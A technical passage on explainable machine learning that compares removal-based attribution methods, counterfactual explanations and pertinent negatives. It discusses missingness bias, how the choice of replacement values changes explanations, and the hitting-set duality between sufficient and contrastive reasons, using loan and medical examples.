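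They also equate removal with the method of difference, one of the philosopher John Stuart Mill's methods for finding causes. In the chapter *Of the Four Methods of Experimental Inquiry* of his *System of Logic*, Mill describes it as comparing cases in which a phenomenon occurs with cases "in other respects similar in which it does not". A rejected application and the nearest approved one are such a pair, since they differ only in the change set. Mill's definition therefore fits the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues at least as well as it fits removal, which often leaves the decision unchanged and then provides no pair to compare. The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* also lists concomitant variation, the study of how one quantity changes along with another. Raising an income step by step and watching the estimated risk fall is an example.

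Psychology also offers some guidance on replacement values. According to norm theory, people judge what is normal by recalling or imagining cases in which some features stay fixed and others vary. Covert and colleagues compare this to averaging over replacement values, but the theory does not specify which cases to include. To decide that, they use Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's finding that when people imagine how a bad outcome could have been avoided, they tend to undo something surprising rather than introduce something unlikely. Covert and colleagues take this as support for the conditional rule, which gives likely values more weight. But the people in that research were proposing changes that would have altered the outcome, so the finding supports plausible counterfactuals just as much.

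### Simplicity and completeness

A single altered input reveals little about a model, and showing the influence of every feature would take many. Covert and colleagues argue that attribution scores can provide more insight because they summarise many subtractive counterfactuals. For lender A, the Shapley value of 7/12 for low income is calculated from all 16 combinations of signs, whereas the approved application with a higher income is one of them.

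However, scores are harder to understand. Covert and colleagues cite a user study in which people found SHAP's charts more demanding than simpler explanations and were less likely to understand the charts. In another study, longer explanations took more time and effort and sometimes kept people from drawing the right conclusions. Covert and colleagues describe a trade-off between simplicity and completeness. Counterfactuals and small feature sets are simple but less complete than scores for every feature.

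This trade-off is useful for choosing a format, but counterfactuals also contain information that scores lack. For the lender that looks only at income, the nearest counterfactual shows the £30,000 threshold, which no score for income does. Scores also summarise only the replacement values that the removal rule supplies, so when the default is the mean, the calculation doesn't include the approval at £35,000.

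### Counterfactuals that remove evidence

Some researchers define counterfactuals in terms of removing features. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) extends the word-deletion method to features of any type by replacing each removed feature with a value chosen in advance, such as its mean. A set of features explains a decision if replacing all of them changes the decision but replacing only some of them does not. For one rejected loan application, the researchers found three such explanations: the loan amount was above average, the income was below average, and the two credit-score features were both below average.

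One reason to replace values instead of leaving features out is to allow a fair comparison with attribution methods, which also replace values. If the counterfactual and the attribution method both replace a value with the feature's mean, any disagreement between them comes from the type of explanation, not from the removal rule.

The best replacement depends on the application and on who is asking. If a bank's system flags a card payment made abroad, for example, Fernández-Loría and colleagues suggest replacing the location with the cardholder's home country, since this removes what was suspicious about the payment. In the loan example, a manager may be satisfied to learn that the bank rejected someone because of a below-average income. An applicant who wants to know what to change would get a more useful explanation from replacement values typical of similar people who got the loan. Those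 values represent a goal, as in the counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues, rather than missing evidence.

Removing evidence works best for explaining decisions that require evidence, such as flagging a payment. It explains little when the system makes its default decision. If a bank lets a payment through, the explanation is usually just that there was not enough evidence against it.

### Adding what was absent

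Lender A's approvals show the limits of removal more precisely. Suppose lender A approves an applicant whose only warning sign is a low income. Removing that sign cannot reverse the approval. If the replacement values come from an applicant with no warning signs, lender A approves every hybrid, so all four Shapley values are 0. Yet the approval depends on the applicant never having defaulted, because lender A rejects applicants who have both a low income and a past default.

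Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, use the medical term "pertinent negative" for an absence that helps explain a classification. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, and the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. Symptoms that are present and support the diagnosis are pertinent positives. In a test with handwritten digits, their method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top of a 3 would make the network classify it as a 5. The absence of that line is therefore part of the explanation for why the network classifies the image as a 3.

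To find a pertinent negative, the method looks for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

c · loss(x + δ) + β Σ |δᵢ| + Σ δᵢ² + γ · r(x + δ)

The loss is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, and it stops falling once another class leads by a chosen margin. The next two terms keep the addition small and limit it to few pixels. The last term, r, is the error an autoencoder makes when it reproduces the altered image. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and rebuild typical images, so a large error suggests that the altered image is unrealistic. The positive numbers c, β and γ are weights.

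The method only adds to the input when it searches for pertinent negatives and only deletes from it when it searches for pertinent positives. The second search is a version of the "keep" problem, with an empty background as the default. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual. Counterfactuals can therefore reveal reasons that deleting parts of the same input would not.

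Whether a change adds or removes something depends on which value represents absence. In *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data*, Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) explicitly give each feature a base value, which is a value that carries no signal. Unless the user supplies one, the base value is the median for numerical features and the most common value for categorical ones. Pertinent positives may only move features towards their base values, and pertinent negatives only away from them. In one example, a model would have approved a rejected loan if the applicant had had more money in the bank, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. The method counts having no dependants as an addition, even though it sounds like a removal, because the change leads away from the base value. According to the paper, most explanation methods assume base values without stating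 them. Methods that highlight pixels, for instance, treat a blank image as having no information, although a model may classify a blank image with high confidence.

A different base value can turn the addition into a removal. If the replacement values for lender A's approved applicant come from someone with all four warning signs, replacing the answer about past defaults leads to a rejection, so the clean record receives credit for the approval. It also receives credit under the marginal rule if some applicants in the data have defaulted.

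Covert and colleagues observed this effect when they compared 25 methods on handwritten digits. Most of the methods highlighted the gap at the top of a 4, which distinguishes it from a 9. Methods that use empty pixels as the default could not, because the gap is already empty. Pertinent negatives therefore count against using absence as the default, but not against removal in general.

### Images in which everything changes

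A change set is of little use when a method alters almost every feature. Some image methods avoid this by editing selected regions, while others use a generative model to create a new version of the picture. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) divides the field into these two groups. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using a photograph of a jay. An existing generative method turned it into a realistic picture that the classifier classified as a bulbul, another bird. But it had changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so it was practically impossible to tell which change had flipped the prediction.

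They solve this by choosing a region R in advance and leaving every pixel outside it unchanged. The result is again a hybrid whose change set lies inside R. For the jay, changing only the head and changing only the body each flipped the prediction, giving two separate explanations.

Attribution scores can select the region automatically. Sobieski and colleagues score every pixel, add up the absolute values of the scores within small square cells, and keep the cells with the highest totals. In a picture of a squirrel, the highest-scoring 5 per cent of the area covered only the animal's head. The image may change only within the selected cells, and the counterfactual shows what change there is enough to alter the prediction.

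A generative model then fills the region, guided by the classifier towards the target class. FIDO-CA, one of the earlier selection methods, also uses a generative model, but it fills the region based only on the rest of the image. If both methods replace the jay's head, FIDO-CA generates a head that fits the surrounding image, removing the original evidence. The method of Sobieski and colleagues generates one that the classifier recognizes as a bulbul's, adding evidence for another class. Both run the classifier on a hybrid with the same change set, but only FIDO-CA tests how the classifier does without the original head.

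For the same reason, a flip does not prove that the original prediction relied on the region. Painting a bulbul into an empty corner of the photograph might also change the prediction, even if the classifier had not used that corner before.

Other methods take the new content from a real image. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) replaces regions of one picture with regions from a picture of another class until the decision changes. It exchanges only matching parts, such as one bird's head for another's. On three image datasets, this made the explanations 27 per cent more semantically consistent than those of a competing method. Each replacement is realistic by itself, but it is evidence for the other class.

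### Direction and size

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) distinguishes highlighting the regions that led to a prediction from showing how regions would have to change to produce a different one. To compare a counterfactual with a set of scores, we have to keep only the change set and discard how its features change. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) describes the same loss of information for minimal contrastive sets, except where the variables are binary.

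A change set lists which features a counterfactual changes, but not the direction or size of a change to a numerical feature. Suppose a hospital's model issues a warning if a patient's resting heart rate is below 60 or above 100 beats per minute. For a patient at 120, the nearest counterfactual has a heart rate of 100, and for a patient at 50 it has a heart rate of 60. The change set is {heart rate} in both cases, although the first patient's rate has to fall by 20 and the second's has to rise by 10.

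### Where removal and change coincide

For contrastive reasons, changing features is equivalent to removing them. The worst-case removal rule behind sufficient reasons defines v(S) as the lowest possible risk with the features in S fixed. If a lender rejects everyone with a risk above 0.5, a set C is a contrastive reason for a rejection exactly when v(N∖C) is at most 0.5, since some replacement values for C then lead to an approval.

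Bassan and colleagues note that contrastive reasons and counterfactuals coincide when distance is the number of changed features. The features changed in a nearest counterfactual then form a smallest contrastive reason. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) relates contrastive explanations to adversarial examples under the same distance. The match therefore does not show whether the replacement values are realistic.

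The smallest set to remove also matches a counterfactual's change set exactly, provided that v represents the decision and each feature has one fixed default value. If removing S flips the decision and no smaller set does, then setting the features in S to their defaults gives a counterfactual whose change set is S. Lender A's {1} is an example.

If the rule averages over several replacement values, the match holds in only one direction. When removing S brings the average risk down to 0.5 or less, at least one of the averaged inputs must have a risk of 0.5 or less, so S is a contrastive reason. But S can be a contrastive reason even if removing it leaves the average risk above 0.5. For the applicant with an income of £20,000, changing the income to £35,000 flips the decision, but the other three incomes keep the average above 0.5.

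An individual counterfactual only partly matches a removal. Its change set is a contrastive reason, but its new values depend on the old ones because the search looks for an input close to x. Even if the two patients differ only in heart rate, the search replaces 120 with 100 and 50 with 60, whereas a removal rule must treat both patients alike once it withholds the heart rate. Nearest counterfactuals therefore violate the same condition as blurring and LIME's treatment of categorical features. A comparison with attribution scores can use their change sets, but not their new values, as the result of a removal.

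## How much the choice of replacement values changes the answer

Attribution scores, feature sets and counterfactuals all depend on the model's output for artificial inputs. If such an input is unlike anything in the training data, the output may change for reasons unrelated to the importance of the replaced features. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show this with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. The network correctly detected a brain tumour in a scan, but its prediction changed to "healthy" when they blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour and left the tumour visible. A method that scores patches by the change in output would score those irrelevant patches as important to the diagnosis.

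These errors were systematic. Blacking out patches pushed predictions towards "healthy" across many scans, even when the central patches, where tumours were most likely, stayed intact. Researchers call this kind of shift missingness bias, and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class for complete inputs and for inputs with features removed.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to unfamiliar inputs because readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a special mask token. The mask never occurred in training, so the output for it depends largely on the training settings and the network's random starting weights,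 and the word's score therefore depends on them too. A common objection is that we can't tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal find this too weak because, for one trained model, the replacement caused the change and there is no second cause to separate from it.

### A score, a feature set and a counterfactual

The problem affects all three kinds of explanation. For scores, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* provides a test in which the right answer is known. The task is to detect outliers among artificial records with 20 features. In a normal record, every feature is a noisy reading of the same hidden number, 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features are readings of the opposite number, so they should receive the five highest scores. The detector classified every record correctly, but Shapley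 values computed under the marginal rule failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when there was little noise, and in two thirds when there was more. The conditional rule made far fewer errors. The marginal rule did worse because it mixes values from records based on 0 with values from records based on 1, and these hybrids really are outliers.

Hase and colleagues looked for sets of 5 to 50 per cent of a text's words that would preserve a classifier's confidence in its prediction. They tried random sets and kept the best. One task was to decide how two sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. For an ordinary network, the best sets gave an average confidence 1.5 points higher than the full text did. For a network that had also been trained on incomplete texts, the best sets gave a confidence 15.4 points lower. Hase and colleagues conclude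 that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find a set that pushes the confidence to an extreme. A set can therefore look sufficient without containing the evidence the network learned to use.

The earlier example of the lender whose model uses only savings also applies to counterfactuals. In the lender's data, low income and little savings always occur together, so a second model that rejects everyone with a low income would have made the same decision about every past applicant. The counterfactual with the fewest changes gives a rejected applicant ample savings under the first model and a high income under the second. Nobody in the data has ample savings with a low income, or a high income with little savings. Because both models fit the data equally well, the counterfactual the applicant receives depends on which one training happened to produce.

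### Differences between removal rules

Covert and colleagues measured the effect of the removal rule by varying it while keeping the model the same. The model uses 12 census features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers combined six removal rules with five ways of calculating scores and compared the resulting 30 methods on 256 people. The default-value rule and uniform replacement gave very different scores from the other rules. The default-value rule used a feature's mean or most common value, while uniform replacement drew values evenly from the feature's range, so that rare values counted as much as common ones. The marginal rule, the surrogate and the retrained models gave fairly similar scores.

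This does not prove that the two outlying rules are wrong. Covert and colleagues used the retrained models as their reference because they regard the conditional rule as the ideal. The test was also an easy one for the marginal rule. Drawing each removed feature separately gave almost the same scores as drawing them together from one person, which suggests the features were only weakly related or the model ignored their relationships. The marginal and conditional rules can differ much more when features depend strongly on each other.

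### Tests that favour their own removal rule

The usual tests for comparing explanations also remove features. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features first, so the prediction should soon get worse if the scores are good. An insertion test, as Covert and colleagues ran it, removes the lowest-scoring features first, so the prediction should stay accurate for as long as possible.

They applied both tests to 100 handwritten digits, removing pixels in three ways. The table gives the network's average loss, a measure of its error, for Shapley values calculated under three rules. Each cell lists the insertion result first (lower is better) and the deletion result second (higher is better).

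| Rule used for the Shapley values | Test sets pixels to zero | Test uses a surrogate | Test uses a new network trained on incomplete images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default value (zero) | 0.134 / 10.286 | 0.100 / 0.466 | 0.054 / 0.690 |
| Marginal | 0.125 / 6.797 | 0.025 / 1.451 | 0.023 / 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 0.347 / 4.443 | 0.014 / 3.151 | 0.015 / 3.728 |

When the test sets pixels to zero, the deletion result for the default-value scores is more than twice that for the surrogate scores. When the test uses a surrogate, the surrogate scores do almost seven times as well as the default-value scores. Scores have an advantage when they use the same replacement rule as the test, but they don't always rank first. On insertion with zeros, the marginal scores do slightly better than the default-value scores.

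The test with a new network is less neutral than it looks. None of the explanations used that network, but because it was trained on incomplete images, it approximates the conditional rule, as the surrogate does, and the results are nearly the same. The test also measures how much information the pixels carry about the digit, rather than how the original network uses them.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing deletion results only when every method is tested with the same kind of removal. This makes the comparison consistent, but the chosen removal can still favour one method. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a comparison can also be unfair because the same test can remove different amounts of information for different methods. The paper's own measure corrects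 for the expected loss.

### Two ways of removing words from a prompt

The effect of the removal rule is easy to measure in language models. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much of the original prediction remained, then did the same with 50 random sets of equal size. They tested two removal rules, deleting the other tokens and replacing them with tokens from other texts, excluding any that would indicate a class. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50 per cent is no better than chance.

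Basu and Chakraborty tested seven models with up to eight billion parameters on four English tasks. This gave 28 comparisons for explanations based on attention, the weights a model gives to different tokens as it processes a text. In five of them, switching from deletion to fillers moved the win rate across 55 per cent, which they treat as the minimum for positive evidence. The largest gap was for a Llama 3.2 model on a task about how two sentences relate, where the win rate was 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with fillers. For a Qwen model on the same task, both figures were about 77 per cent.

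Gaps as large as Llama's were unusual. On short texts, the median difference was 1.7 points, and deletion usually gave the higher win rate. On long film reviews, fillers gave the higher win rate for most models, probably because deleting four fifths of a review leaves badly broken text. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

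Removing any tokens tends to damage a prediction, so a large drop in confidence is weak evidence for an explanation. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had a win rate below 50 per cent against random sets, though some, such as one at 49.4 per cent, were too close to chance to count as clear failures. Most of the failures came from explanations based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each token's representation. These explanations often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence.

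### Training on incomplete inputs

One remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of each training text, with the same label but at least half of its words removed at random. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words.

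Without this training, accuracy held up best when Hase and colleagues replaced words with the mask token or blocked the network's attention to them. Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower when they averaged over plausible words from a language model, even though this method produces the most natural text. This result shows a weakness in their use of accuracy as a proxy for how familiar an input is. A plausible new word can be evidence for a different class, so accuracy can fall even when the text looks ordinary.

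Further training changes a model, so explanations of the new model may not apply to the original. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes a model on incomplete inputs before testing its explanations. Basu and Chakraborty object that this shows whether an explanation would be faithful if the model could handle such inputs, whereas an auditor needs to know whether it is faithful to the model in use. Hase and colleagues avoid the objection by using the newly trained network for the task itself, which a developer can do but an outside auditor usually cannot.

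Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the network unchanged. It fits a linear formula to the network's outputs so that the prediction for an incomplete input matches the one for the complete input as closely as possible. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, although retraining worked better on the brain scans. XGBoost, a widely used type of tree ensemble, has built-in support for missing values, but using it increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets. Scores computed with MCal describe the network together with its correction, while the original network still responds to a masked scan as it did before.

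### True to the model or true to the data

Even when a model handles incomplete inputs well, the replacement values still have to be chosen. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. The marginal rule is true to the model because it credits only features the model uses, while the conditional rule also credits features that carry the same information, which makes it true to the data.

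Feature sets and counterfactuals involve the same choice of replacement values, as illustrated by the two models that agree on every past applicant. The table gives explanations for the rejection of an applicant with a low income and little savings.

| Explanation | Model that uses only savings | Model that uses only income |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, marginal rule | income 0, savings 1/2 | income 1/2, savings 0 |
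| Shapley values, conditional rule | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| Smallest set with v = 1, marginal rule | {savings} | {income} |
| Smallest set with v = 1, conditional rule | {income} or {savings} | {income} or {savings} |
| Counterfactual with the fewest changes | ample savings | high income |
| Counterfactual that resembles a past applicant | both | both |

Explanations differ between the columns when they are true to the model, but not when they are true to the data. For counterfactuals, the choice is between changing few features (sparsity) and keeping the result close to the data (plausibility). *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes how both enter the search. The distance that Wachter and colleagues use favours sparsity, and other methods add a term for plausibility.

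If the lender uses the savings model, an applicant who saves more will get the loan without a higher income. The sparse counterfactual is then better advice, since the plausible one includes an unnecessary change. But if the lender later switches to the income model, the extra savings won't help. The plausible counterfactual works under both models, though it requires the applicant to raise both savings and income.

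Chen, Janizek and colleagues support their argument with two experiments. In the first, a linear model estimated the risk that borrowers on a lending website would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the highest-ranked ones to their averages, one after another. The estimated risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result is less informative than it seems, because the marginal Shapley value of a feature in a linear model is

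φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its average. That is exactly the change caused by setting the feature to its average, so the test shares its removal rule with one of the two competitors.

The second experiment used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 than the marginal ranking did. The model was a type that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others, and the conditional rule gave those others credit too. Training a different linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also improved the marginal ranking. A researcher looking for causes can therefore change the model instead of the removal rule.

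The conditional rule can also reveal indirect influences. One mortality model did not use body mass index, but the index still received credit because it was correlated with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. An auditor could use this kind of credit to check whether a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. But the credit does not prove such reliance, because body mass index would also receive credit if the model used waist circumference for good medical reasons.

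### Small changes to the input or the model

Lin and colleagues prove how much scores can change when the input or the model changes slightly. For two inputs x and x′, the Shapley values φ satisfy

‖φ(f, x) − φ(f, x′)‖ ≤ 2√n · g · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Under the default and marginal rules, g = L, the most the model's output can change per unit of change in the input. Under the conditional rule, g = L + 2BM. Here B is the largest size of the output, and M limits how quickly the distribution of the removed features can change with the values of the kept ones. If the features are independent, M is 0 and the bounds are equal. Otherwise the conditional rule has the weaker guarantee, because a slightly different income can change which savings are likely. The bound requires an output that changes gradually, so it does not cover a yes-or-no decision that jumps at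 a threshold.

The order is reversed when the model changes from f to f′. The difference in Shapley values is at most 2√n times the largest difference between the two models' outputs. That largest difference is taken over all conceivable inputs under the default and marginal rules, but only over realistic inputs under the conditional rule. The savings model and the income model give the same output for every realistic applicant, so their conditional scores must be equal, as the table shows.

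Lin and colleagues confirmed this with two logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. Two of the features always had the same value. One model gave the first a weight of 5 and the second a weight of 0, and the other model reversed these weights. The conditional Shapley values were almost the same for both models, while the default and marginal values could differ greatly. The conditional rule's advantage shrank when the two features were less strongly correlated.

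The theorems describe the worst case and can be far too pessimistic. When features are perfectly correlated, the conditional bound for input changes is infinite, although the changes observed in the experiment were modest. The theorems also assume exact conditional averages, which are rarely available. Still, they suggest that making the model less sensitive would help. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, made Shapley values more stable on wine ratings and handwritten digits with little effect on accuracy. On a set of photographs, strong weight decay also made the network less accurate.

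### Manipulated explanations

A developer can change scores that depend on unrealistic inputs without changing the decisions about real people. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* shows this with a network that predicts income from census data. The researchers continued its training with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people, but the marginal Shapley value of sex, averaged over the dataset, fell to zero. The conditional values stayed similar to the original ones.

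The zero score for sex can accurately describe the network's formula, which may use other features as a proxy for sex instead of using sex directly. But it misleads an auditor who takes it as evidence that the treatment of men and women has changed. An explanation that is true to the model can therefore miss discrimination that one true to the data would reveal.

Two other value functions are designed to resist such manipulation without using the conditional rule. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) tested JBshap on census networks altered mainly in their response to unrealistic inputs. JBshap's scores varied little between the altered networks, with a standard deviation below 0.01 for every feature. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes ManifoldShap, which runs the model only on inputs close to the data.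 ManifoldShap is also meant to avoid crediting a feature only because it is correlated with one the model uses.

Counterfactuals can be manipulated too. Slack and colleagues trained models for loans and violent crime that appeared to require equally large changes from two groups of people. When they slightly altered one group's inputs, the search found counterfactuals that were 2 to 20 times closer. In their loan example, adding half a year to a man's age was enough. The models were no less accurate than ordinary ones, so checking accuracy would not have exposed them.

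This manipulation relies more on weaknesses in the search than on unfamiliar inputs, since step-by-step methods such as DiCE can miss the nearest counterfactual. Slack and colleagues found that the search became more robust when they added noise to the starting point, allowed fewer features to change or used a simpler model.

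## How sufficient sets and minimal changes determine each other

If sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons allow the same replacement values, a complete list of one kind determines the complete list of the other. Someone who knows every minimal set of features that guarantees a rejection can work out every minimal set of changes that could reverse it, without running the model again. Shapley values contain less of this information, so two lenders' models can give identical values for the same applicant but require different changes to reverse the rejection.

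### Sets that meet every possible change

A sufficient reason preserves the decision whatever the other features are, while changing a contrastive reason can flip it with the others held fixed. It follows that

S is a sufficient reason if and only if N∖S is not a contrastive reason.

If S does not guarantee the decision, some input agrees with x on S but receives a different decision. That input differs from x only on features in N∖S, so N∖S is a contrastive reason. Conversely, if N∖S is a contrastive reason, changing only features in N∖S can change the decision, so S does not guarantee it.

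A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one feature with every set in the collection. It is minimal if dropping any of its features would make it miss one of them. The duality theorem has two halves:

- The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive reasons.
- The subset-minimal contrastive reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal sufficient reasons.

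To prove the first half, suppose S shares no feature with some contrastive reason C. Then C lies inside N∖S. Adding features to a contrastive reason leaves it contrastive, since the added features can keep their original values. So N∖S is contrastive and S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, then N∖S is a contrastive reason that shares no feature with S. The sufficient reasons are therefore exactly the sets that meet every contrastive reason. A set that meets every minimal contrastive reason meets them all, because every contrastive reason contains a minimal one. The second half follows by exchanging the two kinds of reason.

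Lender A's minimal contrastive reasons are {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. A set that shares a sign with each of these must contain sign 1 and either sign 2 or both signs 3 and 4. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, which are lender A's two minimal sufficient reasons. The minimal hitting sets of these two sufficient reasons are, in turn, the three contrastive reasons. Sign 1 alone hits both, and a hitting set without sign 1 needs sign 2 and either sign 3 or sign 4, which gives {2, 3} and {2, 4}.

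Even an incomplete list is useful. Once an applicant knows that {1, 2} is a sufficient reason, they know that no change will help unless it involves their income or their past default. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that a feature can flip a decision on its own exactly when it appears in every minimal sufficient reason. For lender A, low income is the only such feature.

Some decisions have no such feature. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example with five features and three rules, applied in order. The first rule returns "no" if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the second returns "yes" if x₃ is not 1, and the last returns "no" otherwise. If every feature equals 1, the answer is "no", and the minimal sufficient reasons are {1, 2} and {3}. Reversing the answer requires changing feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, so the minimal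 contrastive reasons are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Features 4 and 5 appear in neither list. By the duality, a feature belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive reason.

### From faulty devices to classifiers

The theorem comes from research on fault diagnosis. In 1987, Raymond Reiter published a theory of how to find a device's broken parts from a description of how it should work. If the device misbehaves, certain groups of components cannot all be working, and Reiter called these groups conflict sets. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain the behaviour. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

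Ignatiev and colleagues applied this result to classifiers in 2020. They treat the applicant's feature values as a list of statements and add the false assumption that the model made a different decision, which creates a contradiction. A minimal group of feature values that contradicts the assumption on its own is a sufficient reason and corresponds to a conflict set. A minimal group whose withdrawal removes the contradiction is a contrastive reason and corresponds to a diagnosis.

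Their theorem covers changes that lead to any decision other than the original, but not changes that must lead to a particular one. Suppose a lender can approve an application, reject it or refer it to an employee. If a higher income would turn a rejection into a referral, {income} is a contrastive reason, although the applicant still has no loan. The sets of changes that lead to approval need not be the hitting sets of the sufficient reasons for rejection.

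The duality also requires both kinds of reason to be defined over the same inputs. If nobody can undo a past default, an adviser might exclude that change, which leaves {1} as the only minimal contrastive reason for lender A. The only minimal sufficient reason is then also {1}, because a low income guarantees rejection for every applicant with a past default. The duality would fail if the restricted changes were paired with {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, the sufficient reasons for unrestricted inputs.

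### Listing every explanation

The duality makes it possible to list all explanations without checking all 2ⁿ sets. One common kind of procedure keeps a list of the sufficient reasons and a list of the contrastive reasons found so far, and repeats three steps:

1. Find a smallest set S that meets every known contrastive reason and contains no known sufficient reason. If there is none, stop.
2. Check whether S guarantees the decision.
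3. If it does, drop features from S until it is a minimal sufficient reason. If it does not, N∖S is a contrastive reason, so drop features from N∖S until it is minimal.

Every round adds a new explanation to the lists. A sufficient reason inside S is new because S contains no known one, and a contrastive reason inside N∖S is new because S includes at least one feature from every known one. For lender A, the procedure could run as follows.

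| Candidate S | Guarantees rejection? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | no | contrastive reason {1} |
| {1} | no | contrastive reason {2, 3} |
| {1, 2} | yes | sufficient reason {1, 2} |
| {1, 3} | no | contrastive reason {2, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | yes | sufficient reason {1, 3, 4} |

The next candidate would have to contain sign 1 but not sign 2, and therefore both signs 3 and 4. The only such set is {1, 3, 4}, which is already on the list, so the search is complete.

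Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to list all explanations for every input in six datasets, on subjects such as income, lending and reoffending. The models were tree ensembles with 50 trees per class. On five of the datasets, this took less than three seconds per input on average. On the sixth, a German credit dataset, it took an average of 17 seconds and a maximum of 193, because each decision had on average 59 minimal sufficient reasons and 67 minimal contrastive ones.

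All six datasets had more contrastive reasons than sufficient ones, but the contrastive reasons were shorter. Their average length per dataset ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 features, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may therefore prefer contrastive reasons. That is plausible for a single explanation, but users are unlikely to read 67 of them.

For decision lists, which apply rules in a fixed order, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that finding even one minimal sufficient reason is NP-hard. In their experiments, however, they could usually enumerate all the explanations.

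### The contrastive value function

Let v_suff(S) be the probability that defines δ-sufficient reasons: that a random input z which agrees with x on S receives the same decision. Bassan and colleagues pair this sufficient value function with a contrastive one, the probability that the decision flips when the features in S vary and all others keep their values:

v_con(S) = Pr(F(z) ≠ F(x) given z_N∖S = x_N∖S)

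Both functions run the same experiment, with different features held fixed. When N∖S is fixed, the decision either flips or stays the same, so

v_con(S) = 1 − v_suff(N∖S)

Since v_suff(N) = 1, the right-hand side equals v_suff(N) − v_suff(N∖S). This is the definition of the dual game v*, which measures the value lost when S is removed. The contrastive value function is therefore the dual of the sufficient one. In the earlier example with independent signs, low income alone preserves lender A's rejection with probability 5/8, so varying the other three signs flips it with probability 3/8.

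The identity also holds for whole models, where both functions are averages over x. It connects two separate propositions of Bassan and colleagues, that with independent features v_suff is supermodular and v_con is submodular. In any dual game,

v*(S ∪ {i}) − v*(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i}))

The right-hand side is the amount feature i adds under v to the set of features outside S ∪ {i}. As S grows, that set shrinks, so if i's contribution rises with set size under v, it falls with set size under v*. Each proposition therefore implies the other.

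The hitting-set duality does not carry over so easily. Consider again the classifier "x₁ or not x₂" at the input (1, 1), where the empty set preserves the decision with probability 3/4 and is therefore the only minimal set for δ = 3/4. Letting x₁ vary flips the decision with probability 1/2, so {1} is a contrastive reason at any threshold up to 1/2. The duality would require these two sets to share a feature, but the empty set has none. Its proof relied on a sufficient reason staying sufficient when features are added, whereas here adding x₂ to the empty set lowers the probability of preserving the decision to 1/2.

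For whole models, adding a feature never lowers v_suff, so the same proof applies. The minimal sets with v_suff(S) ≥ δ are then the minimal hitting sets of the sets with v_con(C) > 1 − δ.

### Why a game and its dual have the same Shapley value

The identity between v_suff and v_con implies that Shapley values based on keeping features always equal those based on changing them.

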